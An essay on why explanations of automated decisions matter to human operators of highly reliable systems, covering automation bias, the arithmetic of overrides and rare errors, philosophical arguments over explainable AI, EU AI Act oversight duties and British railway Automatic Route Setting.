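# Why explanations of automated decisions matter for operators of highly reliable systems

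## Operators, explanations and the arithmetic of rare errors

An operator is a person who supervises an automated system in use and can accept, correct or stop its decisions. Operators work in railway signalling centres, cockpits and power station control rooms, and more recently with software that ranks job applicants or recommends a treatment. A system is highly reliable if its operator may work for days or years without encountering a wrong decision. An explanation is information about why a system made a decision, beyond the decision itself and a general accuracy figure. For example, "Valve 4 closed because pressure sensor B read above its limit" is an explanation, but "Valve 4 closed; this controller is right 99.9% of the time" is not, because it gives no reason for the closure.

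The case for giving operators such reasons is less obvious when the system is highly reliable. If a controller is right 999 times in 1,000, nearly every reason will accompany a correct decision, reading it will take time, and an operator who disagrees with the controller will usually be wrong. Some philosophers conclude that reliability is enough by itself. Whether they are right depends on what the operator is there to do, when the reason arrives, and some arithmetic that most people's intuition gets badly wrong.

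### The operator's tasks and the timing of a reason

*Automation*, a short essay by the MIT engineer Sheridan, divides the supervision of machines into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Planning and programming mostly happen before the system starts running, and other people often do them. Operators on shift are left with three tasks: monitoring the system, working out what is wrong and intervening when a problem occurs, and accounting to a manager, an investigator or themselves for what happened. The last task goes a little further than Sheridan's "learning from experience", because an operator who let a wrong decision through may have to answer for it.

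An operator can receive an explanation at three times. During training, it can cover how the controller weighs its sensors and the conditions in which those sensors tend to fail. The operator uses this to build a mental model, a personal picture of how the system works that helps predict what it will do next. When the system makes a decision, the explanation is a line on a screen. Afterwards, it is a log or a debriefing that someone can use to reconstruct the event.

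Explanations have different uses before, during and after a decision. An operator can learn from a message at the time of the decision that sensor B is stuck tonight, which training could not have covered. But the message tends to come when the operator has the least attention to spare, since organisations often bring in automation precisely because people already have too much to do. An explanation given afterwards is too late to save the batch, but people are no longer in a hurry when they receive it, and what they learn can go back into training. Crews can also do some of the work in advance. If they have agreed what the system will do at each stage, and on what condition it will change course, they can often infer the reason for an action without a message.

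In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) draw a related distinction between comprehensibility and traceability. Comprehensibility means that operators can understand and predict what the automation does, so that they rely on it appropriately. Traceability means that after a failure the plant's owners and regulators can find out how and why it happened, and prevent another. A plant may well have one without the other. For example, an event log that takes a team of engineers a week to read gives excellent traceability but doesn't help the operator on shift.

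### Transparent and invisible automation

"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, a transparent design lets the operator see the system's goals, reasons and expected results. In remote operation and network design, a transparent technology is so well made that its users forget it is there. Skraaning and colleagues call these "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" transparency, and suggest "apparency" as a new name for the first. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), a paper on AI systems inside companies, cites the same distinction from philosophy, between "reflective transparency", how far a system allows its user to see into its mechanisms, and "transparency in use", where the user can attend to the job without noticing the tool. It is simplest to keep "transparency" for the seeing-into kind and call the other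 kind invisible automation.

Invisible automation can be good engineering. Electronic stability control in cars silently compensates when the tyres lose traction in braking or steering, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Skraaning and colleagues see little technical reason to make such a system visible to the driver. They also warn that showing operators everything about an advanced system will almost certainly overload them. But drivers do not have to supervise stability control, whereas an operator who must catch a system's errors cannot correct a function without knowing that it is running.

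The same report describes a level between a full view and none, which it calls attainable comprehension. The operator gets a simplified rationale for automation whose inner workings are too complicated to follow. Much of the work on explaining machine learning aims at something like this, using separate techniques to describe the behaviour of an opaque model after it has been built. A simplified rationale may sound right but omit whatever produced the decision, and an operator who has only the rationale cannot tell.

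### Relying too much and relying too little

The standard terms for what goes wrong when people use automation come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, for example by accepting a wrong decision or using a system outside the conditions its makers tested. Disuse is failing to rely on it when one should, for example by rejecting a correct decision. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

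Disuse and misuse have different causes. False alarms often lead to disuse, because people who have answered many of them stop responding. Sometimes operators avoid automation because they are attached to the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control, mentions a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Misuse often comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes a range of harms to this bias, from false legal accusations to deaths.

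In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka separates automation bias into two kinds of error and measures both. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the aid did not announce it. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's directive without checking it, or despite what other instruments show. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid did not announce six, and on six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

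Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group, so taking the aid away would have been a mistake.

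The students estimated that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. Overconfidence in the aid's accuracy therefore cannot account for what they did, and a more exact accuracy figure would probably not have helped them. They were undergraduates with a short training session, and their aid failed far more often than a highly reliable system does. Professionals may check more, but because their systems rarely fail, they have far fewer chances to find out that checking was worthwhile.

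### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper centres on that lack of occasion. She starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates everything that can be specified. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These mostly involve abnormal situations, which are rare in a good system. Handling them takes skill that needs practice, and the automation has taken over the routine work that used to provide that practice.

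She applies this to several kinds of skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again, and will have to take over when the process is already misbehaving. Knowledge fades too, since people quickly retrieve only what they use often, and they forget classroom teaching that isn't combined with practical exercises. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get it, but an operator who must step in within seconds doesn't have that time.

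Monitoring is no easier, since experiments going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm has failed, and operators will not watch equipment closely after it has worked well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The company also installed the computer because it decides better than a person, so Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for a person to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.

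Bainbridge writes that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a speed that a person can follow, even where another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the steps back to where the disagreement starts. This is an early argument for explaining individual decisions. She also suspects that a display can be too helpful. People remember best what they have had to think about, so operators who take in information without effort may know less about the plant when the display fails.

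She mostly recommends practice, either a short period of hands-on control in every shift or regular time on a simulator. She argues that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training. She reports no experiment of her own. She draws on other people's studies of process plants and cockpits, and her claim about training is a conjecture, though it follows closely from what those studies found about skill and attention.

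### What an operator's overrides do to the results

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and 100 of them, or one in 1,000, are wrong. Its operator catches 90% of the errors but also overrules 2% of the correct decisions.

The operator rightly overrules 90 wrong decisions and misses 10, but also wrongly overrules 2% of the 99,900 correct decisions, or 1,998. Only 90 of the 2,088 overrides, or 4.3%, are therefore justified. If every override turns a wrong result right or a right result wrong, the system with an operator produces 2,008 wrong results (the 10 missed errors plus the 1,998 wrongly overruled decisions), compared with 100 without one.

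To see when the operator helps, write *p* for the probability that a decision is wrong, *h* for the share of wrong decisions the operator catches, and *f* for the share of correct decisions the operator overrules. The operator removes *p* × *h* errors per decision and adds (1 − *p*) × *f*. The results improve only if

*f* < *h* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

With the numbers above, the limit is 90 divided by 99,900, or about 0.09%, so the operator can wrongly overrule at most about one correct decision in 1,110. Even with perfect detection (*h* = 100%), the limit rises only to 0.10%.

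| Errors caught | Correct decisions overruled | Overrides | Share justified | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | – | 0 | – | 100 |
| 90% | 2% | 2,088 | 4.3% | 2,008 |
| 100% | 2% | 2,098 | 4.8% | 1,998 |
| 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 8.3% | 1,009 |
| 90% | 0.09% | 180 | 50% | 100 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 20 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 60 | 83% | 60 |

In the table, raising the share of errors the operator catches from 90% to 100% prevents ten wrong results, while halving false overrides from 2% to 1% prevents 999. An operator who catches only half the errors but hardly ever overrides a correct decision does better than one who catches every error but overrides 2% of correct decisions. In a highly reliable system, an explanation given at the moment of decision may therefore be most valuable when it keeps the operator from overriding a correct decision, for example by showing that a valve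 closed for a sound reason the operator had not noticed. People who ask for explanations usually want them for the opposite purpose, to expose the machine's mistakes.

Alarm designers face the same problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* points out that a sensitive detector with a low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because collisions are so rare that even a small error rate over ordinary driving produces more false alarms than there are collisions. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to designers who set alarm thresholds without accounting for this base rate. The same reasoning applies to the operator in the example, who is trying to detect rare mistakes by the machine.

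All of this treats a missed error and a needless override as equally bad, which they often are not. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a general criterion for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. It compares their expected values, using the miss and false alarm rates of both, the prior probability of a failure, and the value of each outcome. This can reverse the conclusion in the example, because the 90 errors caught outweigh the 1,998 needless overrides if a missed error is more than about 22 times as bad as a needless override. If an override only pauses a process for a few minutes and a missed error wrecks it, the cautious operator is well worth employing, even though about 22 of every 23 overrides are needless. If an override turns down a qualified applicant or sends an aircraft off its proper course, the ratio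 may be far below 22, and the operator then does more harm than good.

### How little a clean record teaches

When errors are rare, operators learn only slowly from experience how far to trust a system. If each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 decisions is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the system were wrong twice as often, the chance would still be about 14%.

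An operator would need to see about 3,000 decisions without an error to conclude, at the usual standard of 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most one in 1,000. At that standard, the run must be long enough that a system with exactly that error rate would produce it no more than 5% of the time. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* of about 2,995. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on an event's probability at 3/*n* after *n* trials without the event. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), as a caution against reading too much into a complication rate of zero. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can exclude only a risk above 3% at that level of confidence.

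At 50 decisions a shift, 3,000 decisions take 60 shifts. For a system that errs once in 100,000 decisions, reaching the same confidence takes 300,000 decisions, or 6,000 shifts, which is most of a working life. An operator of that system would encounter an error about once every 2,000 shifts.

These figures overstate what operators can learn from experience, for two reasons. First, they assume that errors occur independently, but a stuck sensor or a badly drawn map can cause a run of errors after years without one. A clean record from before the fault is very weak evidence of how the system will perform once the sensor sticks. Second, a clean record contains no examples of errors, so operators who have seen 3,000 good decisions have reason to think failures are rare but do not know what one looks like. Training that explains what the system depends on can fill part of that gap, because an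 instructor can describe a failure that no trainee has experienced. Bainbridge makes a similar case for simulators, which can give people experience of improbable events, but notes that they cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of.

### When a check is worth its cost

Operators rarely choose between blind acceptance and an override. They can look first. Looking costs time and attention, and it pays only if

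probability of an error × chance that the check detects it × loss if the error goes through > cost of the check.

Suppose an automated decision has a 0.001 probability of being wrong, a check has a 0.9 chance of detecting the error, and an undetected error causes a loss of 10,000, in money or any other unit. The check is worth 0.001 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 9. If it costs 10, a sensible operator accepts the decision without checking. This is correct by the calculation, even though it looks like complacency. If an explanation shows at once which sensor drove the decision, the operator can compare one reading instead of a dozen. Suppose the cost then falls from 10 to 5, which makes checking worthwhile. Over 100,000 decisions, checking every one prevents 90 errors worth 900,000. The checks cost 1,000,000 in total at 10 each, and 500,000 at 5 each.

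The system was equally reliable before and after, so we cannot judge whether a reason is useful by reliability alone. A reason is useful if it reduces the effort of checking, including the time it takes to read. Finding out whether it does requires experiments with people who have real advice in front of them. Checking can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which this happened with a computer aid, because the operators went on making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

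The rule also assumes that a check never leads an operator to overturn a correct decision. If each such reversal loses 10,000 and reversals follow just 0.09% of checks on correct decisions, they cancel the gain of 9. Persuasive explanations that cast doubt on correct decisions can easily cause reversals at that rate.

Explanations can also change the first number in the rule, the probability of error. One error in 1,000 is an average over all decisions, and some are riskier than others. Suppose an explanation shows that a decision relied on a single sensor, and that one in 100 such decisions is wrong. The check is now worth 90, well above even the old cost of 10. The operator can then leave most decisions alone and check the few risky ones, which the average error rate can't identify. This works only if explanations of doubtful decisions differ from those of sound ones. If both read equally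 well, the probability stays at 0.001 and the explanations only add to the operator's reading.

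## The argument that a reliable system needs no explanation

The philosophers who think reliability is enough write mostly about medicine. They argue that demanding reasons can harm patients, though the demand seems especially natural in a field where a wrong answer can kill someone.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The ethicist Alex John London made this argument in a 2019 essay. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Withholding either drug until doctors understood how it worked would have been a mistake, since experience already showed that it helped.

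Doctors have also done harm by trusting theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinyl palmitate to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of these participants were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

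London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is patchy. Suppose an opaque system detects 95% of cancers and an explainable one detects 92%. Among 10,000 people with cancer, a hospital that chooses the explainable system will miss 300 more cases. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Buijsman (2026) notes in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that empirical studies have not found a clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability, so it is unclear how often hospitals face such a choice.

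London argues that regulators should restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for named conditions, and that hospitals should keep auditing it. London's example is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues found that it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking matched the data because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of the low score could have killed them. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care most, since nobody had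 validated it for that.

London is right about the statistics. A hospital can compare the scores of patients with and without asthma without examining the network's internals, but only if someone thinks to check asthma. A list of the factors that weigh most heavily in the model can reveal one that nobody thought to test.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that aspirin and lithium are treatments, not decisions. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still give reasons for prescribing it to a patient, such as supportive trials and improvement in similar patients, and a colleague can evaluate those reasons. A system that recommends treatments makes part of the doctor's decision, so we should compare an opaque system to a doctor who gives no reasons, not to a drug whose mechanism is unknown.

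London's argument against prioritizing explanation is also limited to fields where people know too little to explain why something works. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people know enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand. Much of the automation that operators supervise is closer to structural engineering, because engineers wrote its rules and know what each sensor is for. Telling an operator why a valve closed takes the operator's time and attention, but it does not make the controller any less accurate.

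### Believing a dose that nobody can derive

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a theory of why doctors can be justified in believing an opaque system. Their theory, computational reliabilism, builds on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process behind it, whether or not the believer can say how that process works. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. They argue that medical staff are justified in believing that a given dose is correct because dose-AI is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. The staff do not have to follow the calculation, which no human could do anyway.

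Staff need evidence that dose-AI is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma take four "reliability indicators" from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation compare a program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis checks whether a result comes from core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations shows how people have designed, coded and run such systems before, and with what results.
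- Expert knowledge covers the judgements of specialists, who may reject a system that does well on technical tests.

Buijsman illustrates the last indicator with a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The program might perform well on a test, but it would not count as reliable because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality. Reliability also varies from place to place. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, a system that advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

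They doubt that explanation tools can do better than this. Such a tool is often a second program that describes the first, for example by marking the parts of a scan that influenced a diagnosis. A doctor then needs a reason to trust the second program too, because the doctor cannot tell whether its explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision. Buijsman (2023) accepts this worry for tools that approximate a complicated model with a simple one, but not for all tools. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output, and anyone with access to the system can test it by making that change. They learn something true about the system, though most of its workings remain obscure.

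Durán and Jongsma propose adding transparency to the reliability indicators and describe it as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

Durán and Jongsma also conclude that a justified belief does not yet justify an action. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want people to stay in the loop and assess what the system recommends instead of obeying it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a commentary that discusses this gap between belief and action, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues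 (2021) find some of the arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear".

The doctors in this example accept the output and decide what to do about it, but an operator often has to judge whether the output itself is wrong. Reliabilism is little help with that, because the system's track record is the same for every dose, including the occasional bad one. A nurse who has just weighed a patient at 61 kg could not tell from an accuracy figure that the dose is wrong, but can reject it if the screen shows that dose-AI used a body weight of 82 kg.

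### Other means to the same ends

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that interpretability is usually a means to another end, and that people who treat it as the goal overlook other means. She considers three ends: justifying belief in a system's outputs, preventing discrimination, and reconciling a system's judgement with a person's.

Her answer on justification is much the same as Durán and Jongsma's. On discrimination, she argues that a bank can compare outcomes across groups, look for bias in the training data and correct it without understanding the model's inner workings. Robbins (2019) gives a supporting example in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*. An algorithm that classified moles as malignant or harmless performed poorly on dark skin. Skin colour was not one of the factors it used, so an explanation of a single classification might not have revealed any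 prejudice. Comparing error rates between groups would reveal the problem directly.

Reconciling judgements is closest to the operator's work. Krishnan argues that it helps to know which indicators the person and the system each used. If they reach the same conclusion from different evidence, each judgement supports the other. If they used the same evidence, their agreement is not fully independent support, though it may suggest that the person is reasoning well. People can find out which features a system tracks by examining its training data and testing it, without following its internal steps.

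Sometimes an operator can resolve a disagreement with even less information. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 99.9% of the time, an operator does so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The system is right and the operator wrong in 0.999 × 0.05, or 4.995%, of cases. The reverse happens in 0.001 × 0.95, or 0.095%, of cases. So when they disagree, the system is right about 98% of the time, and an operator with no other information should defer to it.

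The operator is still right in about one disagreement in 54, and an organisation that employs someone to catch errors wants them to keep to their judgement in those cases. The percentages are the same in every disagreement, so they can't identify which cases those are. Knowing which indicators the system used might help the operator identify them, for instance if the operator knows that one of the sensors is faulty. But that information is already an explanation. Krishnan's argument therefore counts against having to follow an algorithm's internal steps, but it does not show that an operator can do without any reasons at all.

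Buijsman's 2023 chapter adds that a list of indicators may not be enough. When two people draw opposite conclusions from the same facts, we ask each of them why. Similarly, when an operator and a system reach different conclusions from the same gauges, a list of those gauges won't show which one is right.

### Which decisions need a reason

Robbins thinks the usual demand for explainable AI is misdirected, because a decision needs an explanation if it can cause harm, whoever or whatever makes it. When his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself, but when she suddenly starts dancing, he accepts "I don't know" as an answer. It would be odd to demand that children in general be explainable. Similarly, a program's decision to reject a loan application needs an explanation, but a program's move in the board game Go does not.

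Robbins also argues that the explanation should go to the person using the system, so that they can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the decision. A rejected loan applicant may be interested to learn that their debt-to-income ratio counted against them, but only someone who knows lending can judge whether it should have. That person has much the same role as an operator.

Robbins rejects reliability as a justification for a harmful decision. If the world's best heart surgeon leaves a sponge in a patient and a nurse asks why, it is no answer to say that the best surgeon in the world decided to. Robbins therefore agrees with London only in part. He opposes a rule that all AI must be explicable, but he holds that machine learning should not make decisions that require explanation.

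His reason is that a person can use an explanation only if they know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and someone who knows that could write those considerations into a conventional program without needing machine learning. Buijsman replies in a 2023 chapter that recognising good reasons is much easier than writing rules. Most people can tell a good driver from a bad one, or a cat from a dog, without being able to write a program that does so. Engineers turned to machine learning because such programs are hard to write.

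The catch also assumes that operators check only whether a consideration is of an acceptable kind, but they can also check whether it is true at the time. High pressure is an excellent reason to close a valve, and an engineer can put it into a rule, but the rule will still close the valve wrongly if the pressure sensor is stuck on a high reading. Operators therefore have something to check in conventional programs too.

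One of Robbins's examples shows how hard it is to sort decisions by risk. An algorithm listens to emergency calls and alerts the call handler when it detects a voice pattern associated with cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for the handlers, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that it cannot cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without it. But he records a colleague's worry that handlers may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the algorithm detects one. Skitka's students similarly missed events that their aid failed to announce. The algorithm may still save many lives overall, but its safety depends on how handlers act once they are used to it.

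### A reply on the critics' own terms

Buijsman begins his 2026 reply by accepting the critics' standard, which he takes to be that a procedure should be judged by how often it leads to the right outcome. By that standard, a form of trial might be called just if it usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. He argues that the critics have measured the wrong thing, because a high-risk system usually advises a person who makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on both. He cites experiments by Schemmer, Dell'Acqua, Spatola and others in which people rejected good advice or relied too heavily on advice. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, had made a similar reply to London, arguing that a less accurate system may serve patients better if it is interpretable.

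Explanations do not necessarily help, and Buijsman concedes that most current ones do not. When researchers show people which features mattered most to an output, or what change would have altered it, reliance and performance improve little or not at all. He points out that the people in these studies also get no better at predicting what the system will do. In his view, they have not really received an explanation, so we can learn little from the studies about what real understanding would achieve.

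This may be right, but it makes the claim almost impossible to refute, since any explanation that fails to help can be dismissed as not a real one. Buijsman's better evidence is a handful of studies in which people relied less on a system's wrong answers when they were given explanations designed to make its answers easier to check. He also argues that people wouldn't bother to explain important decisions to each other unless doing so improved those decisions. That is weaker evidence, because people also give reasons to persuade others or to protect themselves.

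If an operator with an opaque system does worse than the system alone, London could accept every experiment Buijsman cites and still conclude that hospitals should stop letting people overrule good systems. If outcomes are the standard, providing better explanations has to be compared with removing the operator. Because the system's errors are rare, an operator's needless overrides can easily outweigh the errors the operator catches.

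Removing the operator is sound if the system's track record covers the situations it will meet, its errors are tolerable, and nobody has to take over when it stops. Many highly reliable systems fail to meet at least one of these conditions. For example, a plant that shuts its controller down still needs someone who can run the plant. In such cases the operator is there for rare events and must know enough to recognise them. This is a reason to train operators, but not necessarily to explain every decision to them.

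An organisation can also keep people but give them a different task. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops individual outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, someone follows the system's performance over many cases and retrains or redesigns it, as when a designer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy. They warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. Moving people to systemic oversight may therefore be better than asking them to approve thousands of outputs they cannot judge, but it does not help when an individual error needs correcting within seconds.

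Buijsman's argument about reliance shows that we cannot infer good outcomes from a system's accuracy. It does not settle whether the remedy is to explain the system, remove the operator or change the operator's job.

### Finding out what went wrong

Buijsman's other argument, about correcting mistakes, holds up better because it applies even if there is no operator. Someone who accepts all the facts behind a decision may still object to the reasoning, but only if they know what it was. And an organisation that wants to prevent a mistake from recurring has to find out why it happened.

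People can sometimes guess the cause of an error from a system's outputs alone. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, probably because the two look alike. Buijsman expects most errors to be subtler. He also admits that his hope for targeted repairs may be partly "wishful thinking", since developers often can do little except retrain a model on different data, even when they know what went wrong. Researchers have begun to identify and alter the parts of neural networks that cause particular behaviour, but the changes do not always have the intended effects.

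Explanations become more important for diagnosing faults as a system becomes more reliable, because investigators have fewer errors to study. If a system makes 5,000 errors a year, they can sort the errors by time of day, location or type of input until they find a common factor, but two errors a year are too few to reveal a pattern. Investigators can create more errors by testing, for example by showing the software thousands of pictures of the moon, but only once they suspect that the moon is the cause. When errors are this rare, a record of which inputs and rules produced each decision may be the only practical way to find the cause. The record can stay in a log until someone needs it, so it doesn't distract the operator while the system is running.

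Buijsman also concedes to the critics that there is no outcome-based argument against using an opaque system if it still gives better results than an explainable alternative, after allowing for people's mistakes in using it and the difficulty of correcting the system. He doubts that this will happen easily when people can only follow the system or actively disagree with it, but this is an empirical question.

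### A supporting role for opaque AI

He proposes using opaque systems in a way that lets a person explain the final decision without referring to them. He gives three examples.

In the first, an AI system helps doctors who suspect sepsis by suggesting hypotheses to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty. The doctors make the diagnosis themselves from the test results, which they know how to interpret, so they can explain it entirely in medical terms. But this explanation leaves out the tests that the system never suggested. If doctors come to rely on the system for ideas, they may fail to consider a disease and be unable to say why. Buijsman acknowledges that the arrangement assumes doctors keep their skill in choosing tests.

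A Swedish breast cancer screening trial replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system. The remaining radiologist and the system examined each image independently, so the radiologist had no AI advice to follow or resist. As Buijsman describes it, a woman went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. If each finds 80% of cancers and their errors are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so together they find 96%. But if each also wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, nearly 10% are called back. Some of these women can learn only that the system flagged their image until the follow-up tests provide reasons.

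The third example is a health insurer whose system scores claims and automatically pays those with a high enough score. Employees evaluate the rest without AI assistance, after being told that these are complicated cases needing human attention. Every customer with a rejected claim can therefore get reasons from a person. The employees also keep making real decisions, which preserves the skills that Bainbridge expected supervisors to lose. The weakness is that no customer will complain when the system wrongly pays a claim, so the company has to find these errors through its own regular checks.

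The insurer can divide the work like this because paying a doubtful claim by mistake costs little, and the screening programme can because a further test will correct a false alarm. An automatic controller often has no option that is safe when in doubt. Leaving a valve open and closing it can both be dangerous, and there may be no time for a follow-up. A person must also decide some of the cases in full, which defeats the purpose of automation if an organisation installed it because people were too slow or too few. Buijsman's proposal therefore suits doctors and claims handlers better than someone supervising a machine that acts by itself.

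### The people decided about, and European law

Other arguments for explanation do not depend on outcomes. Buijsman reviews several philosophers who hold that people need reasons to plead their case, shape their lives around their own goals, or hold those with power over them to account. One of them, Lazar, considers explanation a condition of democratic legitimacy, even if the system serves the common good. These arguments mainly concern patients, applicants and citizens, and an explanation that satisfies them may be of no use to an operator. A letter that explains a rejected loan a week later can help the applicant appeal, but it comes too late to help the employee decide whether to follow the system.

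The European Union's AI Act limits the option of removing people. It regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and the supply of electricity and water. Gaube and colleagues say Article 14 of the Act is meant to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The Act places duties on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it in their work.

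| Article | Who must act | Main duties concerning oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately; supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limits, foreseeable risks and oversight measures |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, noticing anomalies, staying aware of automation bias, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it |
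| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions; give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep its automatic logs for at least six months |

The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Organisations should therefore take their deadline from the Act as amended in 2026, not from the original text.

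None of the three articles expressly requires a reason for every decision. Article 13 requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only where applicable. A provider could argue that good training, clearly stated limits and a stop button are enough for effective oversight. An operator might answer that nobody can interpret an output correctly, or know when to override it, without some idea of what produced it. Which is right depends on the system and on how much time the operator has.

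## Automatic Route Setting on British railways

Since about 1989, signallers in some British control centres have worked with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), a computer system that routes trains and gives almost no reasons for its choices. By 2010, 11 centres were using it. Most research on trust in automation relies on simulators and students, but signallers are professionals who have had years to get used to their system.

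### How ARS chooses between trains

Automatic Route Setting (ARS) routes trains by setting the points and clearing the signals ahead of them, using a timetable it downloads every day. When trains run on time, there is little to decide. Conflicts arise when a late train needs the same stretch of track as another train or has to cross its path. According to *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010), a doctoral thesis based on three years inside the infrastructure company Network Rail, ARS then compares the trains' priority, current delay and expected progress, and sets the route it calculates will cause the least delay.

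Signallers often disagree with ARS's decisions. One complained that a train's priority rises as it gets later, so a late thousand-ton freight train can go first while express trains brake behind it. ARS also has no information about breakdowns, so it can keep a junction free for a train that cannot move while others queue.

ARS repeats its calculation every ten seconds and acts on the answer at once. It has no advance plan to display, so the signaller sees a route on the screen only after ARS has set it. To intervene before a route is set, the signaller has to predict what ARS will do.

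Signallers can query ARS about a particular train, and the reply may be that it is waiting for another train with priority. This helps when traffic has stopped, because the signaller can identify the train holding up the others, take it out of ARS and let the others go. The reply is much less useful for predicting what ARS will do, because the next calculation may give a different result. One signaller told Balfe, "It won't necessarily tell you the truth". Another had learned to believe a message that ARS was holding a train until a certain time, but not a message about priority.

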